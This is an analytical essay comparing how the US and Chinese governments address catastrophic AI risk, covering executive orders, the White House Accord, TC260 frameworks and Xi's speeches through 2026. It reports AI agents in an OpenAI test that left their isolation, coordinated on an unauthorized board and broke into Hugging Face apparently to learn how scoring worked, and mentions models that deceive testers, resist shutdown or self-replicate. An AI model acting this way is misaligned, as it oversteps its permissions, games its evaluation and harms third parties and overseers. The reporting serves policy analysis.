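# How much attention the United States and China pay to catastrophic risk from AI

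## What is being compared, and what counts as evidence

The United States and China are the main builders of frontier AI, which consists of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision) that run on them. Scientists, officials and company heads in both countries have warned that it carries a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of mass death or lasting damage to society. The harm could come from people misusing AI or from the behaviour of AI systems themselves. How seriously each country takes this risk matters to the other, because a government that thinks its rival is indifferent has a reason to race and little reason to negotiate.

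People who know the record well disagree about what it shows. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American developer Anthropic, wrote in 2025 that "China cares about the same safety risks as us." Alex Colville, a researcher at the China Media Project, answered the same year that Chinese regulators use "AI safety" largely to mean political control over what chatbots write. Both men can cite real documents, and much of their disagreement comes from what they mean by "safety" and which texts they choose.

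### Present harms, misuse and loss of control

Present harms include fraud, deepfakes, biased decisions, leaks of personal data and emotional dependence on chatbots. Chinese regulators also count political content that the Communist Party forbids. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, found that control over politically sensitive content had been the core driver of China's binding AI rules. A country can regulate all of these harms heavily while paying no attention to catastrophic risk. Colville notes that some Western safety writers count AI in the service of authoritarian rule as a catastrophe in itself. By their definition, China's content rules are part of the danger rather than evidence that China is concerned about it.

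Misuse for mass harm means using a model to do something a person could not do alone, such as crippling a power grid or making a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. The usual safeguards are filtering the model's answers and monitoring its users. Both work poorly for an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, because users can remove the safeguards and run the model unmonitored, and the developer cannot recall it. Chinese companies increasingly promote open-weight models, while Anthropic and OpenAI keep the parameters of their leading models private. Openness also helps defenders. According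 to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), the model repository Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model, GLM-5.2, to analyse a break-in by escaped OpenAI agents in July 2026, after more restricted American models had proved less useful.

Loss of control means that AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily correct or stop them. It can happen without an ill-intentioned user, so vetting users does not prevent it. A cyberattack counts as misuse if a person intended it, and as loss of control if an AI agent chose to attack while pursuing an innocent task.

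Bengio and colleagues instead sort risks by cause. Their malicious use category includes both scams and bioweapons, and their malfunctions category includes both invented facts and loss of control. These categories suit a survey of the science, but using them to measure concern about catastrophe would mean counting a campaign against fake videos the same as a bioweapons policy.

### What *anquan* covers

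Chinese uses one word, *anquan* (安全), for both "safety" and "security". The phrase *rengong zhineng anquan* (人工智能安全), usually translated as "AI safety", can therefore refer to a model that resists shutdown, a hacked server or a forbidden essay about Taiwan. The same two characters become "Safety" in the English title and part of "Cybersecurity" in the issuing body's name on the cover of *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). The issuing body, TC260, is China's national cybersecurity standards committee and works under the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's lead regulator of AI services.

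Under "AI safety risks", TC260 lists training data that leads a model to produce illegal information, foreign export controls that could cut off China's supply of chips, attacks that agents launch on their own, and AI that escapes human control. Counting the whole list as attention to catastrophic risk would greatly overstate that attention. The Chinese word for losing control, *shikong*, is equally broad. TC260 uses it both for a single malfunctioning robot in a fleet and in its principle that AI must always stay under human control.

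The standards that companies have to meet tend to focus on content. Colville describes one from 2025 that lists 31 "main safety and security risks", with violations of "core socialist values" at the top. Developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and refresh it every month. A pass gives outsiders little evidence about whether a model would help someone make weapons.

Chinese texts on *anquan* are not all about censorship either. In *AI Policy in China*, a 2024 talk, Kwan Yee Ng pointed to a technical document on generative AI that TC260 had issued that February. Most of it dealt with familiar harms, but it also advised companies to watch for deception, self-replication and help with biological or chemical weapons. It set no concrete tests for these risks, and the first draft of the formal standard, in May 2024, left the risks out. Only the individual clauses show which risk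 the drafters had in mind, because translations of the title differ. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated it as "Basic Safety Requirements", while zh-ai-community's *China AI Policy*, an unofficial online index, has "Basic security requirements".

### Attention, commitment and capacity

Attention is what people say about catastrophic risk from AI and how they study it. Commitment is the money they spend, the legal duties they take on and the advantages they give up to address it. Capacity is the ability to test a model for dangerous behaviour and to stop it.

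The 2025 version of TC260's framework illustrates the difference between attention, commitment and capacity. It suggests "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations, which counts as attention because the framework is not binding. It would be commitment if a regulator ordered developers to install such a switch and fined those who did not. Capacity concerns whether the switch would work on an agent that had learned to get around it, which neither the suggestion nor the order would show.

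Commitment is the best evidence of sincerity when it requires a sacrifice that someone without the concern would not make. A sacrifice alone does not prove concern about catastrophic risk. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, a conversation from May 2026, the former White House official Julian Gewirtz described how Chinese regulators were stopping their own AI companies from buying the Nvidia chips they wanted. China gives up a real advantage by doing this, but Gewirtz attributed the policy to fear of foreign leverage, and a government with no worry about catastrophe could have adopted it.

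Companies may have capacity that the state lacks. In the same conversation, Matt Sheehan judged that Chinese developers' testing for frontier risks was "nowhere near" the level of American developers' testing. He thought this was partly because Chinese firms have so many compliance duties that they do not add voluntary tests, while American firms have few duties and put their effort into voluntary testing. This is one analyst's estimate, without figures, though he follows the Chinese debate closely. But the Chinese state can block a model's release, because a developer must file the model with the CAC before it can legally launch it. Ng argued in 2024 that the CAC could use the same procedure to ask about bioweapons if it became worried about them. Once a developer has published a model's weights, neither government can stop the model.

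Safety institutes come up often in this evidence. They are government-backed bodies that study or test advanced AI for serious risks. They add to a country's capacity to test AI, but may have no power to block a release. The American institute is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and its Chinese counterpart is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of institutions.

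A standard is a document that sets technical requirements or testing methods. Many standards are voluntary until a law or regulator makes compliance a condition of doing business. In China this can happen quickly. TC260 published its first framework in September 2024 and had a draft plan of supporting standards ready by January 2025. Within nine months, some of the planned standards for labelling AI-generated content were in force. A Chinese standard on catastrophic risk would therefore deserve more weight than its voluntary status suggests, though less than a rule already in effect.

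### Who speaks for China

In China, a statement's authority depends on its issuer's place in the hierarchy. Alice Miller, a former CIA analyst, formulated this rule, and The China Project's *Who speaks for the Chinese government?* (2017) applied it to the press.

The Party has authority over the state. Its highest body, the Politburo Standing Committee, consists of Xi Jinping and six other leaders. Wang (2025) writes in *Political Discourse, Debate, and Decisionmaking in the Chinese Communist Party* that leaders give the greatest authority to documents they approve collectively, such as five-year plans and the reports of Party Congresses. A sentence about AI in such a document has survived months of redrafting. The Central Committee's plenum of July 2024 called for oversight systems to ensure AI safety, and Ng considered this one of the strongest public signs of concern among top leaders.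 Xi's speeches also carry more authority than ministry documents. He said in Shanghai in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control".

The State Council, China's cabinet, ranks below the Party leadership. The ministries and regulators, including the CAC, come next and write most of the binding rules. A foreign ministry spokesman speaks for the state to other countries but does not set duties for developers in China. TC260 ranks lower still. The CAC guided its framework, and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei contributed to it, but it has no legal force. State think tanks, such as the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), give advice and run tests.

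Individual scholars, even eminent ones, rank last as evidence of a state's position because they cannot commit the state to anything. Three of the best known in CnAISDA are Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister; Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner; and Xue Lan, who advises the State Council. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls them policy entrepreneurs, people who try to influence the state and sometimes succeed. Foreign readers easily mistake scholars' work for state policy. For example, the zh-ai-community index lists two draft AI laws as official documents, although scholars wrote them as proposals.

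Wang describes two practices in Chinese politics that distort any count of public statements. Officials show loyalty by repeating the leadership's phrases word for word, so ten speeches with the same sentence about human control may reflect a single decision. The Party also debates internally and publishes the result, so public silence on a risk does not prove that nobody has raised it.

The middle of September 2026 was a good test of this, because American AI leaders had just called for slower development and Chinese sources of every rank replied. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reported that the *Global Times*, a commercial tabloid under the Party's main newspaper, called Anthropic's appeal a "Cold War playbook". The minister of state security wrote that advanced American models threatened China's critical infrastructure. On September 14, foreign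 ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun complained of fearmongering, and TC260 released a new framework urging vigilance over AI that improves itself faster than people can foresee or control. A day later, Guo called for safeguards against AI "getting out of control", according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026). Someone could use quotations from these few days to portray China as either scornful or worried. The tabloid counts least because it ranks lowest, and the higher-ranking sources express both suspicion of American motives and concern about the technology.

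### Who speaks for the United States

Authority in the United States is divided, and different parts of the government can publicly contradict one another. A statute ranks highest. Both houses of Congress pass it and the president signs it, or Congress overrides his veto, and it binds companies until Congress changes it or a court strikes it down. An executive order is the president's instruction to federal agencies. It applies to private firms only through powers that the Constitution or a statute already gives him, and the next president can revoke it. A formal rule that an agency makes under a statute is law, while agency guidance, such as the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is advice.

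A presidential remark has no legal force, but it matters because officials adjust to it and the president can turn it into an order the same day. In Congress, a bill, a hearing or a senator's letter shows what some members care about, but most bills never become law. States can pass their own binding laws unless federal law overrides them, so a developer may have duties in one state that federal law doesn't impose. Chinese provinces don't have this independence. Ng found six with policies on large models or artificial general intelligence in 2024, mostly to promote development, and saw these policies as possible trials for national policy.

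### Equal rank, and a date

A fair comparison sets documents of equal rank side by side. The two systems do not match exactly, but workable pairs exist.

| China | United States | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Speech by Xi Jinping | Speech or remark by the president | Chinese officials repeat Xi's wording; American agencies may depart from the president's |
| Law of the National People's Congress | Act of Congress | Party leaders settle the main choices before the Chinese vote |
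| State Council opinion | Executive order | A new American president can reverse course at once |
| CAC regulation | Federal agency rule | American companies often sue to overturn rules |
| TC260 framework | NIST guidance | Sheehan and Singer expect the Chinese text to become binding much faster |
| Provincial policy | State law | States legislate on their own authority |
| Individual scholar | Individual scholar | Chinese scholars write under censorship |

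The usual error is to compare sources from different rows. In 2025 Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote that TC260's framework had brought AI's existential risks, including AI that evolves uncontrollable behaviour, into Chinese policy. In September 2026 The Straits Times carried the headline "Trump brushes off AI doomsaying to guard US lead over China". Together, these suggest that China fears extinction from AI while the United States dismisses the risk. Comparing the *Global Times* with Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent, just as easily makes China look like the reckless one.

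The right comparison for Trump's remark is Xi's Shanghai speech. On that basis, Xi still expressed more concern than Trump in the summer and autumn of 2026, but by a smaller margin than Hong's words would suggest. Xi stated a principle that few would oppose, and in the framework TC260 still calls promoting AI innovation the first priority.

Every finding also needs its date, which composite indexes tend to hide when they reduce each country to a single score. Gewirtz recalled that senior Trump officials at first mocked AI safety. He said they had begun to take it more seriously by May 2026 because Anthropic had given briefings on the dangerous capabilities of its Mythos model. The headline about doomsaying appeared four months later. In China, people involved in the framework told Sheehan in September 2025 that misuse and loss of control were on the agenda, but that they did not yet know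 what they thought about them. TC260 has since rewritten the text.

The evidence has also changed. Bengio and colleagues, who used work published before December 2025, concluded that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control. An official who called the risk speculative in February 2026 therefore agreed with the leading international review, but after July he would also have had to account for the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face.

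## What the United States government has said and ordered

Federal policy on catastrophic risk from AI changed direction twice between 2023 and 2026. President Joe Biden required developers to report on their most dangerous models. President Donald Trump cancelled that requirement on his first day back in office in January 2025, but in the spring of 2026 his officials began looking for ways to examine models before release. The catastrophes officials had in mind also changed, from weapons and systems escaping human control in 2023 to cyberattacks in June 2026.

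### Biden's reporting duty

The duty came from *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, an executive order that President Biden signed on October 30, 2023. It covered "dual-use foundation models", which are large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. The order's three examples were models that could help non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, find and exploit software flaws automatically, or evade human control by deceiving people. It therefore addressed both loss of control and misuse for mass harm almost three years before the Hugging Face attack.

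The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, which gives presidents powers over industry for national defence. Biden told the Commerce Department to use it to make developers report their training plans, who held the models' weights, and how they protected the training and the weights. Developers also had to report the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. Until NIST had written guidance for such tests, the reports had to include any results on biological weapons, software exploits and a model's ability to copy itself.

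The reporting duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (single steps of arithmetic), a threshold no publicly known model had reached at the time. Owners also had to report any computing cluster that could perform 10²⁰ operations a second. Running at full capacity, such a cluster would perform 10²⁶ operations in about twelve days. The threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³ operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, which might help someone design a pathogen.

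These were duties to report, and they gave officials no power to refuse a release, however bad the test results were. Only the first of the order's eight principles concerns the safety and security of AI systems. The rest cover competition, jobs, civil rights, consumers, privacy, the government's own use of AI and leadership abroad. Counting the whole order as attention to catastrophic risk would be the same mistake as counting every Chinese clause on *anquan*.

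A year later the White House (2024) issued a national security memorandum that covered testing in more detail. Biden made the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, the developers' main contact in government, and told it to try to test at least two frontier models before release. The testers were to check whether a model could aid cyberattacks, speed up work on biological or chemical weapons, carry out malicious behaviour autonomously, or automate the development of other models with these abilities. The last two items describe loss of control more concretely than the 2023 order did. The Energy Department was to lead testing for nuclear risks, using classified data. Developers could decline all of this testing, and the institute's 180-day deadline fell three months after Biden left office.

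### "Dominance" in 2025

Technology groups had threatened to challenge Biden's order, according to the news outlet NOTUS. Trump's revocation of the order made a lawsuit unnecessary and ended the testing and reporting requirements that the law firm Linklaters describes. Three days later Trump signed a replacement. Its stated policy, which CustomsMobile reproduces from the notes to the US Code, is to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security, with no mention of any risk from AI.

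At the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, though he added that this did not mean dropping every safety concern. Julian Gewirtz told ChinaTalk that talks with China on AI safety were not possible at the time because the administration did not want them.

In July 2025 some of the older concerns came back in the U.S. government's *2025 AI Action Plan*, whose full title begins *Winning the Race*. The plan called the inner workings of frontier systems "poorly understood". It proposed a research programme, led by the defence research agency DARPA, on interpretability (finding out why a model produces a given output), control and resistance to attack. It also proposed that CAISI evaluate frontier models for "novel national security risks", namely cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear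 or explosive weapons. The plan warned that AI could open new routes to dangerous pathogens, and proposed that federally funded institutions buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen the sequences and verify their customers.

The Plan covered misuse for mass harm fairly fully, but its treatment of loss of control was narrower than Biden's. It treated unpredictability as a reliability problem that would make models hard to use in defence and other settings where lives are at stake, and it did not discuss models that resist correction. The Plan made recommendations to federal agencies and imposed no duties on developers.

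Later regulatory actions had little to do with catastrophic risk. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) describes a review of federal rules that hinder AI, a December 2025 executive order that set up a process for identifying state AI policies to challenge, and a Justice Department task force created in January 2026 solely to challenge state AI laws. In February 2026 the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told a summit in India that the United States rejected global governance of AI, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). In March Trump released a framework for national legislation. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) lists its subjects as children, communities, creators, free speech, innovation and the workforce. The list does not include weapons or loss of control.

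### Mythos and the order of June 2026

The change came from Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with an unusual ability to find security flaws in software. Anthropic began briefing officials on it in about April 2026, and NOTUS reported that the model alarmed both the intelligence agencies and the cybersecurity industry. The House Republican Policy Committee (2026) later warned its members that such models can find unknown flaws on their own, write working code to exploit them, and run complex cyber operations with little human help.

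Cyber results were well suited to persuading sceptical officials because engineers can check whether a flaw reported by a model is real, but they can't check a forecast about loss of control. Officials also had limited time to act. Jordan Schneider, who hosts ChinaTalk, pointed out that if Chinese developers were nine months behind, one of them would have a comparable model in nine months, and criminals anywhere might use it against unpatched water plants.

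Before a draft order appeared in May, some officials publicly compared their plan to an "FDA for AI", Tech Policy Press reported. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve a medicine before anyone can sell it. Trump called off a signing ceremony planned for May 21 because he disliked the text. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," he told reporters, adding that he did not want to get in the way of that lead, according to Newsday. Aides then cut the period for government access to new models from 90 days to 30 and made few other substantive changes, according to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*.

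Trump signed the revised order on June 2 without a ceremony. It is the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), also known as Executive Order 14409, and its central mechanism works in three steps:

1. Agencies develop a classified set of tests for the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which both spies on foreign networks and protects American ones, decides which models score high enough to be "covered frontier models".
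2. A developer can choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days.
3. The developer and the government then choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who get the model early and use it to find and repair their own weaknesses.

WIRED says the access comes 30 days before public release. The order places it 30 days before the developer's planned release to other trusted partners, which may be well before the public release. This difference affects any comparison of the American waiting period with China's filing procedure.

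The scheme covers models based only on their cyber capability. A model that was mediocre at hacking would fall outside it even if it could guide a novice through making a pathogen or deceived its testers. Trump also told prosecutors to prioritize cases against people who use AI, including AI agents, to break into computers. That instruction assumes that a person is responsible, but less than six weeks later OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face with no human culprit.

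The order's firm requirements apply to the government. Agencies had 30 days to prioritise the cyber defence of federal systems and to form a clearinghouse for software flaws that AI helps to find. Section 3(c) rules out reading the scheme as authority to require developers to get a licence, preclearance or permit for new models.

How the scheme has worked since then is hard to judge, because the administration has not published the framework it agreed with developers. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), dated September 9, advocacy groups asked Trump to release it. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) calls the arrangement a secret licensing system in all but name. The think tank says the administration applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models,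 which took them off the market for weeks, and got OpenAI to agree to a controlled release of GPT-5.6. If that is right, officials have used other powers to get much of what section 3(c) says the June order does not authorise. The think tank has long been close to the Democratic Party and was arguing for talks with China, so it had a reason to stress how far Washington had moved.

### Hugging Face, and the remarks of September

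The July attack on Hugging Face gave officials a case of loss of control to respond to. An August 2026 investigation by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, found that OpenAI had been running about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents in a cybersecurity test. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board. About 700 of them joined the break-in without being told to, apparently mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked. Helen Toner of CSET, quoted by the Center for American Progress, called it the "most visceral evidence we have so far" of what losing control could look like.

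OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that internal models had hacked third parties. Both companies paused some training and largely restarted it after strengthening their safeguards. More than 1,300 employees of AI companies then signed a letter asking the government to support international efforts to "pace" automated AI development, and both companies endorsed the letter.

The administration at first addressed other dangers or refused the request. In late August, at a G20 finance meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent previewed an agenda for the coming AI talks with China that reportedly included guardrails to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Those guardrails address misuse and would not have prevented the July attack. On September 8, Bessent rejected a pause: "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

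By September 14, Axios had reported that Trump had rejected guardrails on AI and said the only one needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president. On September 26 he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and three days later he vowed never to "stifle" the technology, according to CBS News and the Associated Press.

### The Accord of September 29

On the same day as the vow about stifling, Trump signed a two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six companies. The companies' signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. "Super intelligence" here just means AI. A separate order that day required agencies to adopt the term wherever the law allows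 and to propose a federal definition within 60 days, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

The companies promised four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and gets problems fixed.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls.
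4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of them.

The first layer names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, so the Accord covers more kinds of misuse than the June order. The signatories also committed to ensuring that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). This commitment addresses loss of control in the form it had taken that summer. The layers do not mention models that hide their intentions from testers or help build their own successors, though Biden's officials had included both in some form.

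The Accord has no legal force. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. The government did not appoint a common auditor or choose a testing method, so each company can choose its own. The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

### Clayton's task force, and December

Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force on October 4 and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of it. Vedomosti's *В США назначили временного главу управления Белого дома по кибербезопасности* (2026) names three others with senior roles: Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael, who runs research at the Department of War, and Scott Kupor, the government's head of personnel. Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that Vance and Bessent are also members. These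 members are senior enough to get things done, but their posts are in intelligence, defence, finance and administration, and none of those named heads a body that tests models for loss of control.

Accounts of the Force's purpose differ in emphasis. Trump said it would coordinate federal efforts to keep America in the lead. Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind* quotes a remit to develop "plans for responding to SI-enabled threats". Vedomosti, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that Clayton's group has 120 days to assess the technology's risks and opportunities and recommend what role the federal government should play in overseeing it. Counting from early October, the deadline is about the end of January 2027. In November Clayton also became acting head of the White House cyber office, so he oversees both AI and cyber policy until the Senate confirms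 Trump's nominee for the cyber post, Kirsten Davies.

By early December the companies had agreed to set up their internal teams and hire outside auditors before the end of the year, and to have the independent committee meet by January 31, 2027, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). The committee is to judge whether the companies are keeping to the Accord. These are still only promises, but the deadlines make the Accord a little easier to check, because a company that misses one will find it harder to claim that it is complying.

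### Congress

Members of Congress have been more willing than the White House to write about loss of control, but they have turned very little of it into law. In July 2023 Amodei told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that within two or three years AI might help more people carry out biological attacks. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would require developers of the most advanced systems to take part in an Energy Department testing programme before deploying them, and the tests would cover loss of control, among other risks. Companies that deployed a system without complying would face daily fines.

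Other texts deal mainly with who should regulate AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The vote left states free to impose their own duties but created no federal ones. In February 2026 senators introduced the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026). According to the law firm Pillsbury (2026), a bipartisan discussion draft (a text circulated for comment) proposed in June a federal framework that would temporarily override some state AI laws.

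After the Hugging Face attack, some members of Congress demanded hearings, and members also joined outside groups in demanding the text of the unpublished June framework. Axios reported in September 2026 that Hawley had opened a Senate probe of OpenAI over the break-in. In the executive branch, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters on September 30 that the commission was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. The FTC investigation is weak evidence of a response to the attack, since Axios reported that it began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack.

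By the end of September 2026, none of this had led to a federal statute on loss of control. The Accord's signatories wrote that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops.

### What each text obliges anyone to do

Quoted alone, Trump's September remarks suggest that Washington does not care about catastrophic risk, and the Accord suggests that it has accepted the warnings. It is better to compare what each requires, of whom, and what happens to those who don't comply. Neither creates a legal obligation, though officials can infer from the remarks that a proposal to slow development will probably fail. With the Accord, Trump promised no inspections and no penalties, and a company can keep its word by hiring a lenient auditor.

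On this reading, the remarks and the Accord hardly conflict. Trump opposes limits on speed and rules imposed by the government. The companies promised him that they would check their own work and let outsiders look at it, which involves neither.

The FTC can sue companies that deceive consumers, and it has treated broken public promises as deception in other fields, such as privacy. Ferguson could in principle apply the same reasoning to the Accord. There is no sign that he plans to, and a case would be hard to win because the four layers are vague.

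The federal government has placed only one general duty on AI developers, and Trump revoked it.

| Date | Measure | Catastrophic risks it names | Duty on developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Biden's executive order | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, evasion of human control | Report on the largest models and their test results |
| October 2024 | Biden's memorandum | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, autonomous malicious behaviour | None; voluntary testing |
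| July 2025 | AI Action Plan | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks; control as a research subject | None |
| June 2026 | Trump's executive order | Cyberattacks | None; voluntary early access |
| September 2026 | White House Accord | Biological, chemical and cyber threats, unintended hacking | None in law; promised controls and audits |

The table does not include actions officials take under other legal powers. If the Center for American Progress is right about the export controls on Mythos and Fable, Anthropic faced a tighter restriction in 2026 than any in Biden's order.

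### Real concern, or a better way to race

Those export controls are also the best evidence that the shift in Washington is sincere. Keeping a leading American model off the market costs an American company money and delays its business, and a government that cared only about winning would hesitate to do it. The Center for American Progress adds that the administration exempted Chinese open-weight models from the June framework, which left American developers with a burden their Chinese rivals didn't have. The timing also supports sincerity, since officials who had mocked AI safety changed their tone within weeks of the Mythos briefings, and the Accord took up unintended hacking within months of the first known cases.

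The same facts can support a more cynical reading. Export controls exist to keep things from foreigners, and denying rivals a powerful hacking tool is an ordinary aim in a contest with China. The exemption for Chinese models followed strong objections from American technology companies, so it may reflect lobbying more than a willingness to accept a handicap. Early access to a model that finds software flaws helps the NSA defend American networks and could equally help it attack foreign ones. In May, while the order was being redrafted, the Department of War announced agreements with eight AI companies to use their systems on its classified networks. Whenever someone proposed a measure that might slow American developers, Trump or Bessent rejected it, citing China.

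The record fits a government that now fears AI-driven cyberattacks on its own country and still wants to build AI as fast as possible. The change on cyber risk is real, since agencies received orders with deadlines and developers reportedly lost sales. On biological and chemical weapons, the administration's 2026 texts mostly restore, as promises, what Biden's officials had already asked for. Loss of control is the newest concern and has received the least attention, so far one clause in a voluntary accord and whatever Clayton decides to recommend. If he recommends testing every frontier model for loss of control and Trump orders it despite the delay to American companies, that would be hard to explain as racing, unlike a plan concerned only with hostile users and foreign models.

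## What the Chinese government has said and written

Since 2023 Chinese leaders have kept saying, in nearly the same words, that AI must stay under human control. Lower-ranking officials have become much more specific. In September 2026 TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, described models that deceive their testers, refuse to shut down and break into outside systems. Texts by higher-ranking authors are generally vaguer, so it is hard to tell how far up the hierarchy officials share these specific worries.

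### Xi in Shanghai

The highest-ranking recent statement is Xi's *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (2026), given at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on July 17. It was his first time attending the conference, according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the research group Concordia AI. Xi made four points, beginning with innovation and open source before turning to risk. He said countries should set up laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and "ensure that AI is always under human control". Near the end, he called for constantly improving measures to "forestall loss of control".

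Xi spoke in general terms. He did not mention a weapon, a kind of dangerous behaviour or a point at which anyone should stop, and the "malicious use" he wanted to prevent could mean making a pathogen or a fake video. Right after the sentence on human control, he asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, a standing Chinese complaint about American export controls. The Associated Press report in Fortune (2026) led with that complaint and with Xi's call for a global effort. His concrete promises, none of which concerned catastrophic risk, were 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, cooperation centres with six international groupings, and a weather-warning system for 30 countries.

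The speech can sound more urgent in excerpts than it does in full. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants governments to stop the development of superhuman AI, quotes it in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of similar statements. In MIRI's excerpt, Xi says that because AI is advancing at a staggering speed, "we must […] constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". In the official English text, the remark about speed leads to a call to develop AI "for the positive, for good and for humanity". Loss of control comes a sentence later, after a request for precise and effective oversight. All the words are Xi's, but the cut links loss of control to the pace of progress more closely than he did. MIRI also leaves out the sentence on overstretching national security.

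Whether Xi appears to be discussing safety or security also depends on the translator. In the official English, he asks how to ensure "security" when algorithms take part in decisions. In another translation, Xi's *Working Together to Build a Just and Equitable Global Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), edited by the China newsletter Sinocism, he asks about "safety". The Chinese word is *anquan* in both cases, so a count of how often Chinese leaders mention "AI safety" in English translations partly reflects translators' choices.

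### The Party's collective documents

The documents that Party leaders approve together carry the most authority, but their passages on AI risk are short. In July 2024 the Central Committee resolved, in the decision of its Third Plenum, to establish a system for overseeing AI *anquan*. This line appears in a paragraph on public safety, along with disaster response, food and drug safety, biosecurity and cybersecurity. The decision addresses the management of generative AI separately, in a paragraph on online content and public opinion, so the drafters seem to have meant more than censorship by AI *anquan*. They did not specify which risks they meant, and these could include both a faulty medical system and an agent that escapes its operators.

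On April 25, 2025, Xi led a study session on AI for the Politburo, the group of about two dozen leaders that includes the Standing Committee. According to the official readout, he told them that AI brought unprecedented opportunities as well as unprecedented risks and challenges. He asked for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, the same measures he would list in Shanghai fifteen months later. Much of the session was about self-reliance in chips and software and about using AI in industry.

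The 15th Five-Year Plan, which began in 2026, follows the same pattern. The Central Committee's October 2025 recommendations for the plan call for better laws, rules and ethical norms on AI. They also list AI among the new fields in which the state should strengthen national security, along with data, biology, nuclear matters, space, the deep sea and the polar regions. The list shows that leaders regard AI as a security matter, but it is as much about protecting China's position in each field as about accidents. The larger theme of the recommendations is spreading AI through the economy.

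Ding Xuexiang, a vice premier and member of the Standing Committee, used much more vivid language in Davos in January 2025. If "reckless competition among countries" continued, he said, "then we will see a 'gray rhino'", meaning an obvious danger that people choose to ignore. MIRI takes the quotation from a C-SPAN recording, so the English is presumably an interpreter's. Many Western safety researchers also fear a race between states, because competitors under pressure test less. But a country that trails in advanced chips also gains if its rival agrees to slow down, so the remark is weaker evidence of concern than it sounds. Ding wanted rules under the United Nations that would make AI "Ali Baba's treasure cave" rather than a "Pandora's Box", and he clearly expected AI to bring benefits.

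### Plans and initiatives from the state

The State Council's 2017 development plan, which set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, called for AI to be safe, reliable and controllable. The problems it listed mostly concerned jobs, privacy, law, ethics and international relations. The plan shows early attention to AI risk in general, but little to catastrophic risk.

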